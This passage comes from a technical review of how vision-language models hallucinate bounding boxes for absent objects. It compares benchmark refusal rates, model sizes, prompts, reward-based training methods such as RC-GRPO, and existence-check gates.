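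Li and colleagues then tried to select the better reasoning. They sampled 16 answers to each query, and a judge model compared the answers in pairs until one was left. On average, 5.7% of the sampled answers to absent queries were refusals. Among the selected answers, the figure was 15.4% when the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model given the reasoning but not the image. It was the same with MiMo-7B-RL, a much smaller text-only judge. With judges given the image and the proposed boxes, but not the reasoning, it was 11.0% and 8.5%.

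So the 16 answers often included a refusal, and reading the reasoning was a better way to find it than looking at the boxes. But this took 16 answers and 15 comparisons per query, and about 85% of the queries for absent objects still ended without a refusal.

### The same models on other tests

Some of these models refuse much more often on other benchmarks than on *GroundingME*, where they all seem unable to refuse. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published N-acc for three Qwen models as a baseline for their training method. The table compares those figures with results from the other benchmarks. All values are percentages of queries for absent objects for which the model refused or wrote no box.

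| Model | *GroundingME* | *KnowDR-REC* | *FineCops-Ref* | gRefCOCO, three test splits | OpenRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 2.9 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 20.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.4–6.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.0 | 18.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 | – | – | – | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0 | – | 58.3 | 70.2–77.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 0.0 | – | 51.6 | 56.5–66.4 | – |
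| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | – | – | – | 43.8 |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 0.0 | – | – | – | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.0 | – | – | – | 73.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a box for almost every absent query on every test. MiniCPM-V-4.6 does the same, with an N-acc of 1.0% on the set that Yang and colleagues used to check their method on another model. The other models with low scores on *GroundingME* score higher on other tests. Qwen3-VL-4B never refused on *GroundingME*, but it refused more than half of the absent queries on *FineCops-Ref* and at least 70% on every split of gRefCOCO.

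The subtlety of the mismatch probably explains much of the difference. OpenRef gives the clearest evidence because it sorts its absent queries by type. Wu and Zhang report these plain refusal rates, in percent:

| Model | Landmarks | Celebrities | Logos | Ordinal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 100.0 | 94.1 | 73.4 | 22.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 100.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 17.4 |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 93.3 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 4.1 |
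| Qwen3-VL-2B | 91.7 | 56.1 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.3 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 48.7 |

Qwen3-VL-2B refused nine in ten queries for absent landmarks but none of the queries with an ordinal term. If a query names the Eiffel Tower and the photograph shows the Colosseum, the query is wrong about the main thing in the picture. A model has to count to reject "the fifth car from the left" in a row of four. InternVL3.5 is the exception and refused ordinal queries more often than queries about celebrities or logos.

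The queries in *GroundingME* are harder still, because each is a long description with one false detail. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,490 altered expressions from RefCOCOg, whose originals average 8.4 words. The model refused 30.5% of these but none of the *GroundingME* queries. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *KnowDR-REC*. Most models made relatively few errors when the expression came from an unrelated image, and all made more when only one fact had changed.

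A model can also get a high refusal score because it is bad at writing boxes. On OpenRef, Mistral-3 scored 70.9 on N3R, the measure that also gives credit for hesitant boxes. Its F1 on queries whose object was present was only 5.9, so its N3R probably reflects missing or unreadable boxes more than recognition that objects were absent. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest N3R, 90.9, but an F1 of only 34.1. Qwen3-VL-8B's N3R of 84.6 is more convincing because the model also had the best F1 in the comparison, 63.7.

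### What the prompt changes

The *GroundingME* prompt explicitly allowed models to refuse, but most did not. Models sometimes refuse without such permission, though. In the basic setting of *KnowDR-REC*, Jin and colleagues asked for a box as in an ordinary localisation test, and Qwen-VL-Plus gave none for 47.5% of the queries whose target was absent.

The form of the refusal may also matter. In training, Yang and colleagues told models to answer "There are none" when the object did not exist. *Point-It-Out* had to forbid that phrase in its prompt for Qwen models, which suggests that these models produce it readily. *GroundingME* instead asks for `{"bbox_2d": null}`, so the model writes the name of the box field before it decides whether to refuse. If Yang and colleagues gave their untrained baselines the same instruction as in training, some of the gap between 0% and 58.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B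 could come from the form of the refusal. Running the same queries with both forms would show how much.

*KnowDR-REC* tests a bigger change of prompt, from a request for a box to a yes/no question on which guessing scores 50%. These are results from the August 2025 version, which covered 16 models:

| Model | Absent queries answered with a box | Yes/no questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
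| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| SPHINX-v2-1k 13B | 93.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70.7% | 57.4% |
| VLM-R1 3B | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.2% | 54.8% |
| Ferret 13B | 94.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.7% | 51.1% |
| GroundingGPT 7B | 100.0% | 47.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest gap. Even if it answered every question about a present person correctly, it must have answered "no" to at least 58.8% of the questions about absent people. When asked for a box, it wrote one for 97.1% of absent queries. If the two settings used the same absent queries, it both answered "no" and wrote a box for more than half of them. The form of the request seems to cause many of the hallucinated boxes in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 Vision as well.

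The other models mostly score close to chance on the yes/no questions, so changing the prompt does not help them much. They may lack the knowledge that the questions require. Qwen-VL-Plus wrote the fewest hallucinated boxes of the models in the table, but its yes/no answers were barely better than chance. Its low count of hallucinated boxes is therefore weak evidence that it can tell whether a person is present.

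### Where the hallucinated boxes go

Each altered expression in *KnowDR-REC* started as a true description of someone in the photograph, and Jin and colleagues compared the hallucinated boxes with that person's position. The percentages below appear to cover only queries for which the model wrote a box, since the figure for Qwen-VL-Plus is higher than the share of queries with an absent target that it answered with a box.

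| Model | Correct boxes, true expression | Boxes on the original person, absent query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 64.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| GroundingGPT 7B | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 56.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 1.0% |

Every photograph shows at least four people, so a box placed on a random person would land on the original person at most about a quarter of the time. Changing a fact in the expression made little difference to the box for the first four models in the table, and GroundingGPT scored exactly the same with true and false expressions.

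Jin and colleagues suspect that the models rely on memorised links between images and people. Another, simpler possible explanation is that the models look for the best match without requiring every detail to be right. Most of an altered expression is still true of the original person, so such a model would choose that person again. Jin and colleagues still emphasise shortcuts in the 2026 version of the benchmark, which covers 18 models. They report "binding hallucination" and conclude that high scores often rest on "fragile visual shortcuts".

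By contrast, the Gemini models and Grok-2 Vision seldom put a box around the original person, although they still wrote boxes for most absent queries. Misread coordinates cannot explain this placement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it located 44.1% of the present targets. Jin and colleagues take the placement as a sign that these three models detected the mismatch, which agrees with their good yes/no answers. Detecting the mismatch makes little difference when a robot uses the output, because the robot would still reach for the box.

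### Model size

Wu and Zhang report "a clear scaling effect" on OpenRef, where larger Qwen models reject queries for absent objects more reliably than smaller ones. Other tests do not support this as a general rule.

| Test and measure | Family | Score by model size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRef, N3R | Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 14.1; 32B: 37.9 |
| OpenRef, N3R | Qwen3-VL | 2B: 38.1; 4B: 37.9; 8B: 84.6 |
| *KnowDR-REC*, no box written | Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 0.0; 7B: 1.3; 32B: 18.7; 72B: 18.8 |
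| *GroundingME*, refused | Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 0.5; 32B: 0.0; 72B: 3.0 |
| *GroundingME*, refused | Qwen3-VL | 0.0 at all six sizes from 2B to 235B |
| *FineCops-Ref*, refused | Qwen3-VL | 4B: 58.3; 235B: 51.6 |
| gRefCOCO validation split, refused | Qwen3-VL | 4B: 77.2; 235B: 65.7 |

Even on OpenRef, the effect of model size varies by category. Between the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, N3R rose from 29.0 to 79.8 on landmarks and from 4.4 to 44.8 on logos. It rose only from 4.2 to 6.9 on ordinal terms, and fell from 19.0 to 12.5 on the subset with varying numbers of targets. A larger model has probably learned more names, which would help it notice that the wrong landmark is in the picture but not that a count is off. In the Qwen3-VL family, the score did not change from 2B to 4B, but more than doubled from 4B to 8B.

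The results of Wu and Zhang and those of Yang and colleagues could both be right, because they compare different model sizes. The largest Qwen3-VL model on OpenRef has 8 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues compare models with 4 billion and 235 billion. Refusal might improve up to some size and then decline, but the evidence for that pattern would come from two tests with different queries and measures, and every Qwen3-VL model tested on *GroundingME* scores zero at refusal.

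Part of the smaller model's lead on *FineCops-Ref* may come from refusing more often overall. Yang and colleagues report combined scores of 63.5 for the 4B model and 69.9 for the 235B model. With three present queries for every absent one, these scores imply a P-acc of about 65 and 76, respectively. The 4B model refused more absent queries but also failed on more present ones, and some of those failures could be over-refusals.

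That explanation does not work for gRefCOCO. On its validation split, the 4B model led by 11.5 points on absent queries and by 12.9 points on the combined score, so it must also have done better on present queries. A model almost 60 times larger is unlikely to be worse at finding objects, so the two models may have handled the prompt differently, for instance when an expression had several targets. On D3, where the reported measure mixes localisation with false boxes, the larger model was slightly ahead, at 36.2 against 34.8.

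Refusal rates can differ much more between generations of a model than between sizes. Qwen3-VL-4B refused 58.3% of the absent queries on *FineCops-Ref*, against 5.3% for the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But newer models don't always score higher. On OpenRef, N3R fell from 90.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 14.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then rose to 84.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of Qwen2-VL's score comes from writing few good boxes of any kind, but the other two models are nearly the same size and both locate objects well, so something other than size must explain most of the gap between them.

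## Training a model to refuse

In ordinary localisation training, every query has a target, and the model learns to reproduce the coordinates of the target's box. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why models write boxes for absent objects. A random box sometimes overlaps the target but "None" is always wrong, so training pushes the model towards writing a box whatever the image shows. Li and colleagues start from the same hypothesis, and both groups tried to fix the problem by training on queries for absent objects.

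Qwen2.5-VL's training data only partly supports this explanation, since it included some queries for absent categories and the 7B model still almost never refuses. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* does not say how many of these queries there were, and they may have taught the model little about subtle mismatches, such as a changed colour or preposition.

Some newer models have a specific output for absent objects. *LocateAnything* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that writes its answer in blocks of six tokens. A box takes up one block, and a "negative block" signals that the queried object is absent. The model can therefore always refuse, but it still has to learn when to do so. The main results cover localisation accuracy and speed, so they don't show how well it learned this.

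### When refusing pays

Training with rewards can make refusal worthwhile, depending on what earns the reward. Suppose the target of a query is in the image with probability p and, if it is, the model's box is correct with probability c. A correct box earns 1, so the expected reward for writing a box is pc. The table shows when refusing earns more.

| Reward scheme | Expected reward for refusing | Refusing pays when | Threshold at c = 0.8 |
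|---|---|---|---|
| Only a correct box earns 1 | 0 | never | – |
| A correct refusal also earns 1 | 1 − p | p < 1/(1 + c) | 0.56 |
| In addition, a false refusal costs 1 | (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p | p < 1/(2 + c) | 0.36 |

The second threshold follows from 1 − p > pc, and the third from 1 − 2p > pc. Without a penalty for false refusals, the model should refuse even when the target is slightly more likely to be present than absent, because its box might miss anyway. With the penalty, it should refuse only when the target is probably absent. A model that is worse at locating objects has more reason to refuse. At c = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.67 and 0.40.

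These thresholds are idealised and only indicate which way each reward pushes the model. A VLM doesn't calculate p and c to compare its options, c varies from query to query, and a short training run may stop far from the best strategy.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a query with a reference answer and raises the probability of each token in that answer. The reference answer is a box if the queried object is in the image and a refusal if it is not. Jiang and colleagues object that this method treats slightly shifted coordinates as simply wrong, as do Yang and colleagues.

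Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In Yang and colleagues' main DPO experiment, the rejected answer was a refusal when the queried object was in the image. When the object was absent, the rejected answer was the box of the object that the expression had described before it was altered.

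Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the model on its own answers. The software samples several answers to the same query, called rollouts, and scores each with a reward. It then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward can depend on how well a box overlaps the target, so small shifts in the coordinates don't have to count as errors. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO with such rewards in the second training stage of Rex-Omni.

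GRPO can learn only from differences within a group. Yang and colleagues used groups of eight. If a model answers an absent query with eight boxes, every rollout earns 0, and nothing in the group shows that another answer would have been better. One refusal changes this:

| Rollouts for an absent query | Mean reward | Advantage of each box | Advantage of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight boxes | 0 | 0 | – |
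| Seven boxes and one refusal | 0.125 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

In the second group, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the refusal's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65, and training makes refusal more likely.

### How RC-GRPO works

Yang and colleagues designed Refusal-Calibrated GRPO (RC-GRPO) to teach refusal without losing the ability to locate objects. "Calibrated" refers here to correcting the model's tendency to write boxes, not to the accuracy of its probabilities. The training set contains 2,000 queries from *FineCops-Ref*, half of them absent, and the prompt tells the model to answer "There are none" if the object does not exist. The first stage adds three things to plain GRPO:

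1. **Forced refusal.** If none of the rollouts for a query is a refusal, the software makes the model generate "There are none". It scores this answer like any other and uses it in training.
2. **A penalty for false refusals.** On a present query, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 earns 1, a worse box earns 0, and a refusal earns −1. On an absent query, a refusal earns 1 and a box earns 0.
3. **Scaled advantages.** The software multiplies the advantages for absent queries by a factor α between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues settled on 0.5.

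Forced refusals apparently apply to present queries too. If seven rollouts for a present query are correct boxes and the eighth is a refusal, the advantages are +0.38 for each box and −2.65 for the refusal, the reverse of the example above. With α = 0.5, the absent query's advantages shrink to −0.19 for each box and +1.32 for the refusal. The training signal against refusing a present query is then twice as strong as the signal for refusing an absent one. Yang and colleagues want this imbalance because a fixed phrase is much easier to learn than accurate coordinates, so a model trained equally on both tends to overuse the phrase.

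The second stage uses the same queries but also asks the model to explain briefly why the object does not exist. A correct refusal now earns only 0.2. The model gets another 0.5 if its explanation contains the false detail and 0.3 if it contains the true one. If the original expression was "the dog in front of the bench" and the altered one says "behind", a refusal with the explanation "the dog is in front of the bench, not behind it" earns the full reward of 1.

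The rule is meant to reward refusals based on what is in the image, but it only checks for words. "Behind" is already in the query, so a model that refuses and repeats the query earns 0.7 without using the image. It may also guess "in front of", the obvious opposite. Still, on 200 refusals, human raters scored RC-GRPO's explanations 3.71 out of 5 for agreement with the image, against 2.90 for those of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

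The second stage had little effect on accuracy on *FineCops-Ref*, where P-acc rose from 69.0 to 69.6 and N-acc from 59.5 to 61.1. It also added 500 training steps and gave partial credit for boxes with an IoU below 0.5. The published ablations cover only the first stage, so they do not show whether the explanations caused this small gain.

### Results on *FineCops-Ref*

Yang and colleagues compared RC-GRPO with other ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The combined score in the table is joint accuracy with three present queries for every absent one. The last column, calculated from P-acc and N-acc, shows for which shares of present queries RC-GRPO would have the higher joint accuracy.

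| Training | P-acc | N-acc | Combined score | RC-GRPO scores higher when present queries make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.6 | 5.3 | 56.4 | less than 93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1 | 95.4 | 46.4 | more than 46% |
| The same, with two present queries per absent one | 40.5 | 90.0 | 52.9 | more than 50% |
| Fine-tuning on absent queries combined with GRPO on present ones | 26.2 | 96.0 | 43.7 | more than 45% |
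| Fine-tuning with an extra penalty for false refusals | 69.8 | 47.6 | 64.3 | less than 99% |
| Fine-tuning followed by GRPO | 47.7 | 89.7 | 58.2 | more than 57% |
| GRPO | 56.9 | 80.0 | 62.5 | more than 60% |
| DPO | 60.9 | 74.8 | 64.3 | more than 61% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | – |

Every method taught the model to refuse, but most made it much worse at locating targets that were in the image. After supervised fine-tuning, it located fewer than a third of them. If the boxes it still wrote were as accurate as before, it must have refused almost 60% of the queries for these targets. RC-GRPO lowered P-acc by only 4 points and raised N-acc by almost 56.

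The results depended heavily on the choice of DPO pairs. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used the base model's own misplaced boxes as the rejected answers, and P-acc fell to 0.6, while N-acc was 65.8. They suspect that the model reduced its loss by making all box tokens less likely, since boxes were among the rejected answers for both kinds of query. DPO allows this because its loss depends on the gap in likelihood between two answers, which can widen just by making the rejected one less likely. But the model can't have refused every query, because with an N-acc of 65.8 it must have written something other than a refusal on about a third of the absent ones.

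### What forced refusal contributes

Yang and colleagues call forced refusal "essential for early-stage exploration". They argue that plain GRPO stalls because a model that always writes boxes never discovers that refusing can earn a reward. Their own results do not support this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Plain GRPO reached an N-acc of 80.0, higher than RC-GRPO, and its problem was that the model refused too often. Removing one component at a time from the first stage gave these results:

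| Version | P-acc | N-acc | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full first stage | 69.0 | 59.5 | 66.6 |
| Without forced refusal | 68.0 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Without the penalty for false refusals | 63.5 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| Without scaled advantages | 60.9 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 56.9 | 80.0 | 62.5 |

Without forced refusal, each score falls by only about one point. The other two components, which both discourage refusal, make a much larger difference.

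A model trained with plain GRPO may start learning to refuse from refusals it samples by chance. Suppose each rollout for an absent query has a 5.3% chance of being a refusal, the same as the base model's N-acc. A group of eight contains at least one refusal with probability 1 − 0.947⁸, or about 35%. Even at 1% per rollout, about 8% of groups would contain one, and each rewarded refusal makes later ones more likely. Real refusals are probably concentrated on the easier queries, so the true share of groups with a refusal may be lower. The Qwen models also seem to produce the refusal phrase already, since the prompt in *Point-It-Out* had to forbid it.

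Forced refusal could matter more for a model that truly never refuses. MiniCPM-V-4.6 would be a better test because its N-acc is only 1.0% before training. RC-GRPO raised this to 53.8%, but Yang and colleagues report no results for that model with plain GRPO or with a version without forced refusal. Forced refusal might also speed up learning without changing the final scores. The software intervened less often as training went on, as one would expect if the model had learned to refuse by itself.

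### The choice between missed targets and hallucinated boxes

RC-GRPO has the highest combined score in the comparison, but it beats plain GRPO only when more than about 60% of queries have a target. If half the queries had a target, fine-tuning followed by GRPO would score highest at 68.7, ahead of plain GRPO at 68.5, DPO at 67.9 and RC-GRPO at 65.4. The untrained model is the better choice when more than 93% of queries have a target, if all errors are equally bad.

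The factor α offers a direct way to choose between the two kinds of error. These are results for the first stage of RC-GRPO:

| α | P-acc | N-acc | Combined score | Score with equal numbers of present and absent queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.6 | 19.6 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| 0.8 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| 1.0 | 60.9 | 74.5 | 64.3 | 67.7 |

At α = 0.2, the model refuses more absent queries than the base model does and has the same P-acc. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 increases N-acc by 39.9 points and lowers P-acc by 4.6, a gain of almost nine points for each point lost. Raising it further to 0.8 gains fewer than two points of N-acc for each point of P-acc lost. On *FineCops-Ref*, a point of P-acc counts three times as much as a point of N-acc, so the second increase lowers the combined score. In a test with equal numbers of present and absent queries,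 α = 1.0 would be best. Yang and colleagues call 0.5 a "Universal Safe Default", but their results support it mainly for uses in which most targets are present.

The amount of training data also shifts the balance. With 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 training queries, P-acc was 58.7, 67.6, 69.0 and 64.2, and N-acc was 75.9, 59.5, 59.5 and 69.5. The model refused more and located less with 5,000 queries than with 2,000, although Yang and colleagues say that performance converges at 2,000. A second random sample of 2,000 gave almost the same combined score as the first, 66.5 against 66.6, so the choice of queries probably doesn't explain the change. Anyone who trains on a different amount of data may have to choose α again.

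P-acc is the same whether a model refuses a query about an object in the image or draws a box around the wrong object. A robot would do better with the refusal, because it would stop instead of picking up the wrong thing. But RC-GRPO penalises the refusal and not the wrong box, on the explicit principle that even a poor box is better than a refusal when the object exists.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this preference more important. If a group contains only correct boxes and refusals, the advantages are the same whether a refusal earns 0 or −1. The penalty makes a difference only when the group also contains a wrong box. If a group contains only wrong boxes and refusals, the penalty gives the wrong boxes positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. Some of the P-acc that the penalty preserves probably comes from lucky guesses on hard queries. *VIRO* (2026) reports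 a similar effect in its localisation system, which has built-in checks. The system finds more of the present targets when it isn't allowed to abstain.

A robot's designer might prefer a reward that penalises wrong boxes instead. Suppose that the reward is −1 for any wrong box, whether or not the target is present, 1 for a correct refusal and 0 for a false refusal. Writing a box then has an expected reward of 2pc − 1, and refusing has a higher expected reward when p is below 2/(1 + 2c). For c = 0.8, this threshold is 0.77, more than twice as high as with RC-GRPO's penalty. Yang and colleagues report no reward variant that works this way. They also do not separate refusals from wrong boxes among the failures on queries whose target is present, so it is unclear whether RC-GRPO increases or reduces the number of wrong-object boxes.

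### Transfer to other queries and models

The refusals that RC-GRPO teaches carry over to gRefCOCO, where people wrote the absent queries by hand. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B were trained only on *FineCops-Ref* and gave these results before and after:

| Model | Test split | Combined score | N-acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | testA | 47.2 → 62.1 | 3.4 → 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | testB | 38.3 → 54.5 | 4.2 → 62.3 |
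| Qwen3-VL-4B | testA | 68.0 → 71.4 | 70.2 → 83.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | testB | 62.2 → 64.8 | 70.2 → 78.4 |

Scores also rose on the validation split, but those results are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that the released version of the split contains no single-target expressions, so researchers who use it may not be running the same test as those who use the original.

Supervised fine-tuning transferred much less well. The fine-tuned model refused 95.4% of the absent queries on *FineCops-Ref* but only 12.8% on gRefCOCO. It located present targets well on gRefCOCO, although it had refused many such targets on *FineCops-Ref*. It may have learned to refuse expressions that sound like those in *FineCops-Ref*, whether or not they match the image. gRefCOCO's expressions may have sounded different enough that it went back to writing boxes.

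RC-GRPO's effect on P-acc differs between models. On MiniCPM-V-4.6, P-acc fell from 61.8 to 52.8, so the untrained model would be better whenever more than about 85% of queries have a target. Qwen3-VL-4B, which already refused often, seems to have lost none. Its combined scores on *FineCops-Ref* imply a P-acc of about 65 before training and 67 after, while N-acc rose from 58.3 to 71.3. On D3, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 9.3 points on descriptions of what is present but by only 2.5 on descriptions of what is missing.

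### Fine-tuning for *GroundingME*

Li and colleagues took a simpler approach and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of present and absent queries. They selected 30,000 present queries from the training part of RefCOCOg and created 30,000 absent ones by altering descriptions. They drew five training sets of 30,000 queries each from this pool, with different proportions of absent queries, and trained a separate model on each set for three passes. They tested the models on RefCOCOg and on *GroundingME*, which has longer descriptions and more crowded images.

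| Absent to present queries in training | RefCOCOg, present | RefCOCOg, absent | *GroundingME*, present | *GroundingME*, absent | *GroundingME*, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.2 | 30.5 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| 1:8 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 32.8 | 3.5 | 27.0 |
| 1:4 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 29.2 | 8.0 | 25.0 |
| 1:2 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 28.7 |
| 1:1 | 86.8 | 94.8 | 31.5 | 16.4 | 28.5 |
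| 2:1 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 25.5 | 27.9 | 26.0 |

Training with one absent query for every eight present ones raised the refusal rate on RefCOCOg from 30.5% to 83.5% and slightly improved accuracy on present queries. This is good evidence that training on absent queries can teach a model to refuse similar ones. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such queries in training caused the original problem, because adding them could help even if the cause was something else.

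These results also contradict Yang and colleagues' view that supervised fine-tuning is inherently unsuitable for localisation. With equal numbers of present and absent queries, their fine-tuned model located 30.1% of present targets in *FineCops-Ref*, while Li and colleagues' model located 86.8% in RefCOCOg. Li and colleagues started from a newer model and used fifteen times as many training queries. Their present queries were also easier, since the original models located 88.2% of the targets in RefCOCOg and 73.6% in *FineCops-Ref*. The two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

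Refusal improved much less on *GroundingME*. The highest refusal rate was 27.9% (56 of the 201 queries with no target), from a model that refused 97.3% of such queries in RefCOCOg. That model also located 107 fewer of the 804 present targets than the original model. All five fine-tuned models had a lower total score than the original. The one trained at 2:1 would have higher joint accuracy than the original only if fewer than about 68% of queries had a target.

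Part of this loss does not come from learning to refuse. The model trained at 1:8 refused only seven absent queries but located 48 fewer present targets than the original. Of those 48 targets, 35 were tiny or partly hidden objects. Fine-tuning on the simpler images and shorter descriptions of RefCOCOg may have weakened the skills needed to locate such objects. A sixth model, fine-tuned on present queries alone, would have shown how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

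Over-refusal more likely explains the further decline between 1:8 and 2:1. The model correctly refused 49 more absent queries but located 59 fewer present targets. The largest drop, from 117 to 82, was in telling similar objects apart, where the descriptions resemble those of the absent queries. Correct answers to spatial descriptions fell only from 74 to 72. This pattern would result if the model had learned to refuse more often when given detailed descriptions of an object's appearance, without becoming much better at checking them. Separate counts of refusals and wrong boxes would show whether over-refusal caused the decline.

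### Choosing absent examples for training

The large gap between RefCOCOg and *GroundingME* raises the question of what kind of absent queries a model should learn from. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both relied mainly on altered expressions. *LookAgain* (2026), which trains models to find buttons and other elements in screenshots, alters the image instead. It covers the target with a patch of the same size copied from one side of it. The wording of the request therefore can't reveal that the target is gone, though traces of the edit might, as with the altered images in *FineCops-Ref*. Only about 300 of the roughly 20,000 reinforcement learning samples (1.5%) are refusals of this kind, while half of RC-GRPO's training queries are absent.

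Absent examples may not have to be subtle. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examined this for question answering, where a model should decline if given the wrong image. The training paired each question with two wrong images, a plausible one from the same domain and one from another domain. The researchers expected the model to learn to notice subtle mismatches from the plausible images. But when they replaced the plausible images with random ones, the model declined just as reliably, even when tested with a wrong image from the same domain.

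The plausible images were instead associated with higher accuracy on questions with the right image. If the same is true of boxes, subtle absent queries would mainly help limit over-refusal. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one on subtle mismatches and one on obvious ones, and reporting their P-acc and N-acc separately.

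## Checking that the object exists before accepting a box

Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually writes a box when asked to locate an object that is not in the image, but it often correctly answers "no" when asked whether the object is there. A system can exploit this without retraining the model by adding a gate, a separate check that decides whether the object exists, and returning a box only if the answer is yes. The gate can use the same model, a model that chooses among regions proposed by a detector, a small trained network, or a comparison of two of the model's own answers.

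### A yes/no question

The simplest check queries the same model a second time, asking whether the object is in the image. Ma and colleagues used the prompt `Is there "{expression}" in the image? Answer yes or no.` The software accepts the model's box if the answer is "yes" and refuses otherwise. The robot pipeline works the same way, having Qwen2.5-VL answer 1 or 0 before it requests a box.

An adjustable version uses the probabilities of the two words at the first position of the answer:

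score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The software accepts the box if the score reaches a threshold. On the validation split of RefCOCOg, the threshold that gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the highest joint accuracy was −3.58. Since e^3.58 is about 36, the software accepts a box unless "no" is more than about 36 times as likely as "yes". The best threshold is so far below zero because the model often gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" even when the object is present.

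Asking the VLM whether the object exists takes little time. Ma and colleagues timed a pipeline that runs a detector once and the VLM once, without writing coordinates. It took 41% as long as having the VLM write a box, or 23% when the 3.8 requests per image in RefCOCOg shared one detector pass. These figures imply that the VLM pass takes about 17% of the time needed to write a box, and the detector pass about 24%. A yes/no question needs only the VLM pass, so it should add about a sixth to the time for a box. If the software asks the question first, it can skip the box whenever the answer is "no".

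This gate fails if the model confirms an absent object or denies a present one. The models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested often confirmed objects that had been painted out of the image. Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the target was present for each of the 1,142 expressions in Ref-Adv-s, a benchmark in which every target is present among similar objects. The model answered "no" to 38% of them, and to half of those that contained a negation, such as "the person not wearing a hat". With the threshold at −3.58, the gate refused only 4% of the expressions.

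### Choosing a region or "none"

Other systems go back to using a conventional detector, which proposes candidate regions. The VLM picks one or refuses by answering "none". It never writes coordinates, so any box in the output comes from the detector.

Candidate-region selection (CRS) fine-tunes a VLM to choose among a detector's top candidates. In ROD-MLLM, a detector also proposes regions, and a multimodal model compares them with the expression. According to Yang and colleagues, ROD-MLLM's training used millions of examples. Rex-Thinker reasons in text about each candidate and may reject all of them.

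Ma and colleagues rebuilt the basic design with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave it five candidates per query, and tried several ways of presenting them. The results below are percentages on the RefCOCOg validation split, with borrowed expressions making up 30% of the queries. The refusal rate in the last row is calculated from the rates they report for easy and hard borrowed expressions.

| How the VLM receives the candidates | Present queries located | Absent queries refused | Joint accuracy |
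|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered boxes drawn on the image | 58.7 | 74.3 | 63.2 |
| List of coordinates | 76.0 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| One true/false question per candidate | 69.2 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| List of coordinates, after fine-tuning | 87.8 | 96.4 | 89.9 |

The five candidates included a correct box for 97.3% of the queries whose object was present, so most of the errors before fine-tuning came from the model's choice. Fine-tuning improved localisation by about 12 points after one pass through 24,000 queries, of which 7,276 were borrowed expressions with the answer "none". Training the same model to write boxes for the same object-present queries improved localisation by less than one point, so the model mainly had to learn to read a list of candidates.

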